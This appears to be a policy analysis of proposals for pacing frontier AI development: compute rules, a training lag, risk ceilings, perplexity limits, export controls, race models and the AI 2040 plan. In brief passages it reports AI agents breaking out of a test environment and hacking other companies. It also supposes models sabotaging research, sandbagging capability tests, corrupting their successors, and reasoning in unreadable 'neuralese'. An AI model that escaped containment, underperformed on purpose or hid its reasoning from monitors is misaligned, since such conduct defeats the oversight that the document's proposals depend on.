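| Rule | Effect on the wait for the Automated Coder | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Delays it if the pause comes first | Lengthens it if the pause comes later |
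| Minimum compute shares | Delays it if the rule starts early | Lengthens mainly the early part |
| Nine-month lag | Delays it more as AI does more of the research | Lengthens mainly the later part, especially if takeoff is fast |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Little | Lengthens mainly the most dangerous part, especially if alignment is hard |

**A full pause.** The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Nobody could then train a new frontier model, although companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready. A pause delays the Automated Coder if it starts before that milestone and lengthens takeoff if it starts after, though developers may make up some of the lost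 time once the pause ends.

**Minimum compute shares.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Serving customers could still help a company improve its AI, for example if it trained on records of their use, so the group would forbid companies to train on customer data or buy data generated by other companies' AI.

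Safety research is harder to police because it often improves capabilities too. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code, rather than ask auditors to separate safety work from capabilities work. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then pay for the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start by setting aside about 5% of compute for safety research, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

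In the case the group modeled, the rule starts when the Automated Coder arrives, so it can only affect takeoff. The group assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%. As a rough estimate from Gan's simpler model, takeoff lasts 28 months rather than 18 if the lab uses a tenth of its compute for capability research instead of the usual half.

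About seven of the ten extra months come in the first half of takeoff. Compute keeps growing while the lab goes slowly, so by the later stages even a tenth of that compute is a lot. The AI Futures Project's own model also puts most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, but the group thinks extra time is worth most near the end. The government could counter this by measuring capabilities and tightening the shares as takeoff goes on.

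Under a **nine-month lag**, companies could keep training frontier models, but could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model would then reach the public before it helped build its successor. The lag would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

How much the rule slows research depends on how fast AI is improving. In a slow takeoff, the newest model might make research four times as fast as people could do it alone, and a model nine months older might make it three times as fast, so the rule would cut the pace of research by a quarter. In a fast takeoff, the newest model might make research twenty times as fast and the older one only four times, so the rule would cut the pace by four fifths. The gap between the two models would narrow as the rule took effect, because models would improve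 less in nine months, but the AI Futures Project still expects the lag to slow research most where takeoff is fast. It suggests that people who doubt AI can rapidly improve itself may accept the rule because they would expect to lose little from it.

An analyst who gives the lag the same effect in every cell will get its value wrong. Suppose the lag adds two months to a slow takeoff and twelve to a fast one, and each extra month raises the chance of a safe outcome by half a percentage point in a slow takeoff and two points in a fast one. If the two takeoffs are equally likely, the rule raises the chance of a safe outcome by 12.5 points. An analyst who used the average of seven months in both cells would calculate 8.75 points.

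The rule probably has little effect on timelines while people do most of the research, but that effect is growing. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If the rule had applied in August, Anthropic would have been using models older than the ones it had in March. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research and whether to exempt safety work.

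Under a **risk ceiling**, the government would set a maximum for how likely each company's work could be to cause an existential catastrophe over a given period. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that likelihood. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1% a month, which it calls enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

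This rule should hardly delay the Automated Coder if the work leading up to it carries little risk. After that, its effect depends on alignment difficulty as well as takeoff speed. A company that could show its next model was safe could go ahead quickly, while one that caught its models trying to corrupt their successors might have to stop. The extra time would therefore come when the danger was greatest. But the rule depends on competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. A hostile government could also misuse it more easily than a limit on compute, by punishing a company through a judgment that nobody could prove was biased.

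The example figures are also a little imprecise. The group's 40% chance of an AI takeover under the rule assumes three companies at the frontier. If each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months that takeoff lasts at full speed. If takeoff were stretched to 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.6% a month for the combined risk to be 40%.

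### When to start

Gan's equation can put rough numbers on the AI Futures Project's point that an early start lengthens timelines more than takeoff, if the equation also holds for the year before takeoff. Suppose the Automated Coder is twelve months away at full speed and the rule cuts capability research to a tenth of compute:

| When the rule starts | Wait for the Automated Coder | Length of takeoff |
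|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 months | 18 months |
| When the Automated Coder arrives | 12 months | 28 months |
| A year earlier | 20 months | 22 months |

The early start adds about eight months before takeoff but shortens takeoff by about six months, because the lab has eight more months to accumulate chips and the same percentage limit then slows it less. In this example, the early start is better only if a month during takeoff is worth less than about 1.3 months before it.

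That comparison assumes that a government that waits will act when the time comes. It might change its mind, or it might not agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until AI is already past that point. If a month during takeoff is worth two months before it, starting early is still better when the government's chance of following through is below about 79%. Early rules also set a precedent and give officials practice. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to start pacing aggressively now, partly because their median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. They all support starting with a moderate measure, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

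### Limits on capability and its growth

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter signed by AI company employees, including senior executives. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training, and Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

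The letter calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't specify how much slower AI development should be. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging companies that cross them to move compute and staff to safety work or to serving customers. It points out that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. An analyst therefore can't assume that "pacing" means slow takeoff, because a takeoff that would have lasted three months might last nine and still count as fast.

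In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to limit AI capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss, which falls as models improve. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to exceed a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal a week later.

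Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a pretraining loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

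Such a limit would delay the Automated Coder if developers reached the limit before building it, and lengthen takeoff if they reached the limit afterward. How long the limit held would depend on how soon researchers met the monitoring milestone. If they found a better monitor within weeks, the limit would change almost nothing, but if monitoring proved very hard, the limit could work like a pause of several years.

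Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and wants to work on shared measures, but notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan argues that if developers could no longer lower their loss, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

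Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It covers 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result carries over to closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%.

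Lucas's objection to economic models applies here, because the data come from a time when nobody was limiting perplexity. A limit would give developers a strong reason to improve the rest of training faster, so it could slow progress less than Ivanov's figures imply. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, the limit could also make developers' systems harder to align, and an analyst would have to record that effect as well as the slower progress.

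Developers would also need a common way to measure perplexity. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. Anthropic also divides text into more pieces per word, and Davidmanheim points out that this would make its models look closer to a shared limit than they are. A lab might also find ways to make its perplexity look worse without making its model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Still, a perplexity limit would catch improvements in pretraining software that a compute cap misses. For this reason, a METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a perplexity limit is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

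Chan, Pachocki and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would also provide for such limits, which regulate takeoff speed directly. For example, a limit of 25 points a year on the Epoch index is above the recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites, so it wouldn't slow current progress or delay an Automated Coder that arrived on that trend. But if AI would otherwise gain 50 points in six months during takeoff, the limit would spread that gain over two years.

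In a grid with columns for slow and fast takeoff, such a rule would do nothing in the slow column and, if it worked, would move scenarios from the fast column to the slow one. It could fail if the government measured only the models that companies release, since companies use their best models internally first. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and by using AI to check the company's research for signs of it.

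## Export controls and coordination: effects on the number of leading developers

A pacing rule slows the developers it covers, so any developers it doesn't cover get closer to the lead. Export controls work in the opposite direction. The United States restricts chip sales to slow Chinese labs and keep its own ahead. Both policies change the number of leading developers, which then affects the speed of development, because a developer with a close rival has more reason to hurry.

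### The rules in 2026

From 2022, US officials by default refused to license sales of high-end AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). China may import at most half as many of these chips as US customers buy and may not use them for military purposes, San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips still could not be sold to China.

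The change seems to have had little effect. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already saying in January that China was rejecting the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The licensed chips still weren't moving in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

In November, the department turned to Chinese companies' practice of renting US chips in other countries' data centers. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China must now identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need new licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way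 have 90 days to get the licenses, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

"Export controls" therefore meant three different policies within a year, and an analyst has to say which one the screen covers.

### How the controls affect Chinese labs

Export controls should most directly reduce the compute available to Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives separate estimates of China's total by two analysts. One counted chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), while the other estimated how much work Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million. Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, so China would have roughly a seventh. Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute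 at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 despite export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement may therefore matter as much as what the controls cover.

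Rented compute is even harder to measure, because cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the low end, the November rule would close a fairly small loophole. At the high end, Chinese companies would be renting more than three times as much compute as ChinaTalk's analysts think they have in total.

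Scarcity also gives labs a reason to economize. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think Chinese firms have taken a leaner approach than American ones, perhaps sacrificing some performance. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, took about eight times as many operations and scored 142, though the margins of error overlap.

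Some of those efficiency gains would probably have happened anyway, since compute is expensive everywhere. Barnett also found that many important innovations need little compute to develop. And because DeepSeek published its methods, American labs could apply them to much larger stocks of chips. Export controls meant to slow Chinese labs may therefore have slightly sped up American ones, which would have shortened timelines.

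Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is another way around a shortage of chips. In 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The accusation doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, and nobody has published a good estimate. A lab that relies mostly on distillation would lose less from a chip ban than one that does its own research, but more if American labs stopped releasing better models.

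Finally, the controls give China a reason to make its own chips. China's refusal to buy H200s fits this, but it is indirect evidence, because Chinese buyers might have objected to the conditions or their government might have been bargaining.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

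Other measures show a smaller gap. The best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Newspapers often report the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage of benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. These figures are weak evidence of how many leading developers there are, because a 3% difference in score could take a month to close on one test and a year on another.

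Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because the gap shrinks when the leader speeds up, even if the difference in capability stays the same. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models equals 8 points on its index, which implies that the frontier was moving at about 24 points a year. At the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites, the same 8 points would be a gap of nearly six months. All these comparisons also use released models, while the leading labs keep stronger ones for themselves.

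Analysts who use "one leader" or "several leaders" as column headings should say how large a lead must be to count, in months or capability, and whether they mean labs or countries. By any of these measures, several American companies are close together and the best Chinese labs are less than a year behind.

### Credit for the gap

Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, a year after the controls began, so it can't show how large the gap was without them. American companies also had more money to spend on chips, so they might have led by seven months even without the controls. The January 2026 relaxation didn't create a natural experiment either, because the chips didn't ship.

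The controls have made compute scarcer or more expensive in China, since otherwise nobody would route servers through Malaysia. How much this has slowed Chinese AI is much less certain, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Halving a lab's training compute then sets it back a little over three months, and cutting it to an eighth sets it back about ten.

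The second figure is longer than the average gap. If the eightfold difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is typical, Chinese labs must have made up some of the difference with better methods or by copying. The calculation leaves out experiments, which also need compute, so it probably understates the effect of the shortage.

### Will the controls preserve a lead or create a rival?

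The case for export controls is stronger for takeoff than for the years before it. Once AI does most AI research, the number of chips a country has will determine how many AI researchers it can run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's economic power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has for running that AI.

Gan's takeoff equation, used above to compare pauses, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a Chinese lab reaches the Automated Coder seven months after an American one. Each spends half its compute on capability research, their compute grows at the same rate, and neither copies the other. The American lab's takeoff lasts 18 months.

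| Chinese lab's compute, relative to the American lab's | Lead at the start of takeoff | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7 months | 3 months |
| Half | 7 months | 6 months |
| A fifth | 7 months | 12 months |
| A tenth | 7 months | 16 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader gains ground because it goes through takeoff later, when it has more chips than the leader had, but a follower with a tenth of the compute falls further behind. Chip controls that made little difference to the gap in 2025 could therefore determine whether one country leads by the end of takeoff. They would have less effect if the Chinese lab could steal the American lab's models, or if the Chinese government gave it most of China's chips.

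The case against the controls is that they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. If Chinese AI companies can't rely on American chips, they have to buy domestic ones, and the sales pay for better designs and factories. China would then no longer depend on American suppliers, and the United States could lose its main means of slowing Chinese AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, justified allowing H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

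Both sides of the debate over chip sales can cite China's rejection of the H200. Opponents of sales can argue that China wants self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, so selling it chips just adds to its compute. Supporters can argue that China wants self-sufficiency because of years of restrictions. It is hard to decide between them without knowing what China would have done if the chips had always been available.

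The two predictions are easier to reconcile if they apply at different times. Building a new chip industry takes many years. If takeoff begins in 2028, the controls probably leave China with much less compute for it. If takeoff begins in 2040, Chinese factories might have closed most of the gap, perhaps sooner than they would have without the controls. The effect of export controls on the number of leading developers therefore depends on timelines, and a pause that delays takeoff by a decade could reverse that effect.

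The controls may also make it harder to negotiate such a pause. The Associated Press reports that in November the Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump responded by suggesting that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a confrontation with China. But the controls could also help negotiations, because an American negotiator could offer to relax them in exchange for limits on AI. Anyone who scores controls and agreements separately will miss both possibilities.

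### Racing with less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of how close rivals affect each other. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals the team's level of precautions.

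Suppose the teams know each other's skill. The leader then takes precautions of

lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the difference in skill between the best two teams. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who builds safe AI and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 can afford a 30% chance of safe AI. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it can only afford 10%.

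The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Information can also make the race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each takes half the maximum precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% if they know both teams' skill. A runner-up that knows how far behind it is also knows how much it must cut its precautions to win, and the leader has to cut its own in response. With five teams the difference is small, 80% against 83%. The result assumes that teams can't use what they learn to enforce an agreement, but governments want the information mainly for that purpose.

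### Racing and coordinating in Gan's model

In the 2016 model, competition makes developers less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) keeps safety effort fixed and models how competition changes speed. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research during takeoff. A lab that finishes sooner gets its profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

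A lab delays by another month only if the delay removes enough danger. If one rule binds every lab, the reduction only has to exceed *r*, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future profits. A racing lab needs a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is N times larger than under a common rule because one lab's delay removes only its own share of the danger. The second is the prize money it risks losing to its rivals. With Gan's numbers (three labs, *r* of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% and π of one half), a racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

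| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan reused the 18 months and the 75% from the pause model, then set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows only what would follow if labs race for these reasons, not whether they do. The common rule also maximizes the labs' joint profits without counting what customers lose while they wait for better AI. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, so coordination still helps, but there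 is much less risk to remove.

The last two rows show that the number of labs affects takeoff speed. Going from two labs to three shortens takeoff by ten months, and a fourth lab shortens it by another three. An analyst who builds scenarios by combining "two labs or four" with "slow or fast takeoff" as if they were independent will therefore give some combinations too much weight. But this result assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

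In this model, safety rules don't replace rules about speed. If a government makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute away from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also had to follow a common rule on research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model labs have as much reason to race as before.

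Publishing all capability findings would work better in theory. If all labs released them at once, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. But the findings would also reach foreign labs, so a policy that ended the race among American companies could narrow the gap between the United States and China and start a closer race between the two countries.

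### When only the leader slows down

One lab cutting its research share alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its share to the coordinated level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. If the lab makes a smaller cut, to 10%, the others barely respond and the risk falls to 68%.

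Those labs start level, but a lab that starts with a clear lead may also lose it by slowing down. In the 2016 model, a team that gives up two thirds of its lead can take only a third of the precautions it could before. The delay could still be worthwhile if the lab learned something valuable about safety in the meantime, but afterward it would be in a close race. A grid that keeps the world in the "one leader" column would count the extra research time but leave out the close race.

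A rule that binds every American lab has the same weakness if it doesn't bind Chinese ones. Under the rule in Gan's table that delays the end of takeoff by twelve months, the American labs finish in month 30. A Chinese lab that starts seven months behind finishes around month 21 if it has as much compute as each American lab, and around month 34 if it has a tenth as much. In the first case, the rule puts China in the lead. In the second, the American labs can accept the delay, which in Gan's model cuts the chance of catastrophe at home from 75% to 47%, and still finish first. Both sides finish at the same time if the Chinese lab has about a fifth as much compute as each American lab.

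Export controls and domestic pacing rules can therefore be worth more together than the sum of their separate scores. It is hard to say whether Chinese labs are above or below that fifth. China's total is about a sixth of the main American cloud providers' 16 million H100-equivalents, but governments can concentrate chips in one project, and the amount of compute Chinese companies rent is very uncertain.

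### A national project

Some policies aim directly at the number of leading developers. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what such a project would need to be safe, without saying whether the government should start one. The government might not have to nationalize any companies. Under a reading of the Defense Production Act that lawyers dispute, the president could direct so much of the country's compute to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

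A merger of this kind could speed up or slow down takeoff. Gan's equation implies that a project with three labs' compute would get through takeoff in about 12 months instead of 18 if it spent the same share on research. But the project would also have no domestic rivals, so it could go much more slowly than three separate labs could. Its likely purpose is to beat China, which suggests that its leaders would choose to go fast.

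China's response would matter at least as much. A public American race for AGI would give the Chinese government a strong reason to merge its own labs and buy or make more chips, which could shorten timelines in both countries. But a government project could probably protect its models better than companies can. According to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their models. Better security would slow Chinese labs and lengthen the American lead.

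Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project's leaders remain able to drop the plan to build AGI quickly if alignment looks too hard. To keep that option, they would set thresholds for halting development, track other countries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement. These precautions affect what the project can do later more than how it begins. If a rival had already started its own crash program in response, stopping the American project would no longer end the race.

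### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. If one state seems about to build superintelligence, its rivals face either an AI that nobody controls or a competitor with overwhelming power. To prevent both, they would covertly interfere with training runs, launch cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strike data centers. If every state knows this, the threat deters them all from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

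If deterrence works, it keeps any one country from pulling far ahead and lengthens timelines, since states hold back from the most threatening projects. If it fails, timelines could move either way. Suppose a national project would bring transformative AI forward from four years away to three, but has a 30% chance of provoking sabotage that sets it back by three years. The expected wait is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9 years, almost the same as before. Looking only at this average would miss that the project makes both short and long timelines more likely.

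Fear of sabotage could also make a state hide its project, or rush through the stage when rivals could still stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals may also hurry, to act before their chance disappears, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did so, and the example therefore shows only that leaders consider preventive attacks.

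Deterrence also requires time. During a takeoff of 18 months, a rival could notice it, issue warnings and attack in stages. In a takeoff of a few weeks, the rival might notice too late, or decide that it had to strike before takeoff began. An analyst who counts on the threat of sabotage to keep several countries close together in AI development therefore assumes a fairly slow takeoff.

To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, data centers far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. A state that can threaten sabotage, or hold its rival to an agreement, can use what it learns from this openness to make both sides slow down. In the 2016 race model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other, but they can respond to a rival's progress only by racing harder.

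## A plan that changes its own scenario: AI 2040 and the compute built up during a pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal, the two countries inspect each other's data centers and can destroy them if the agreement fails. The plan would change timelines, takeoff speed and the number of leading developers, and the direction of some of those changes depends on whether the agreement lasts.

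### From the deal to superintelligence

Little happens in the story until 2029. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The next president then has five options, as Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare in August 2026. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to slow China down, from strict export controls to sabotage. Plan A is a deal with China to build up AI slowly and under inspection. Plan S is a deal to shut down frontier development.

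The president chooses Plan A, and the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy because few companies design such chips and few factories make them. Finding the existing chips is harder. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the method in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Most chips are in data centers too large and power-hungry to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5%. The chips then go to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

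Companies keep training better models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The companies also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By 2035, AI is as good as the best human experts in practically every field. The two countries then pause development for five years, while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers. Development resumes in 2040, once researchers trust the AIs enough to let them build superintelligence.

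In AI 2040, most of the progress in the 2030s comes from adding compute, while governments hold back software progress. With enough compute, developers can use a large model that reasons in text people can read. To perform as well, a smaller model might have to reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Inspectors can also guard chips, whereas a new algorithm could leak to a secret project.

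Alexander gives three reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might also reach a dangerous takeoff in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, someone may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on hardware too small to monitor.

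80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people who wrote the plan don't think it is likely to happen, or that it would be safe. They put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments did.

### The dry tinder critique

The compute that helps the plan work would also make its failure more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. This is a stronger version of the usual hardware overhang argument, because governments would be adding compute on purpose.

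According to the AI Futures Project, the world's stock of compute grows under the plan by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. It therefore grows roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033 (three years at 0.7, or 2.1 orders of magnitude) and roughly another 100-fold by 2040 (one more year at 0.7 and six at the midpoint of 0.2, or 1.9 orders of magnitude).

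Forethought also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that takeoff goes about five times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 5² = 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600. The 2040 figure is very sensitive to the inputs. It falls to about 240 if compute grows at the low end of the plan's range and rises to about 1,600 at the high end. Kokotajlo also gave Lawfare a lower guess, that takeoff goes about three times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute.

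| When the deal collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | Length of a one-year takeoff, if tenfold compute makes it 5 times as fast | The same, if 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5-fold | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The bottom row extrapolates a rule of thumb over four orders of magnitude, and some steps in AI research take time however many chips a lab has. Suppose a one-year takeoff included 30 days of waiting that compute couldn't shorten. Even if everything else went 625 times as fast, takeoff would last about a month, making it only twelve times as fast overall. A month would still give governments very little time to respond.

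Banned algorithms would add to the problem. Under the plan, companies can look for new algorithms if they publish them, and the participating countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once.

Many more developers would also be capable of a fast takeoff. By the plan's figures, 1% of the world's compute in 2040 would be a hundred times the world's total in 2030. Forethought thinks this would make the pause unstable. A single project that secretly broke the rules might have superintelligence within a week, so anyone who suspected a rival of trying this would be tempted to do it first.

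Finally, the plan would bring China much closer to the United States. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and other countries 45%. Forethought describes China as nearly catching up on compute, which slightly overstates the change, since China would have only 57% as much as the United States. That is still up from 10% before the deal, and China would also have all the published algorithms.

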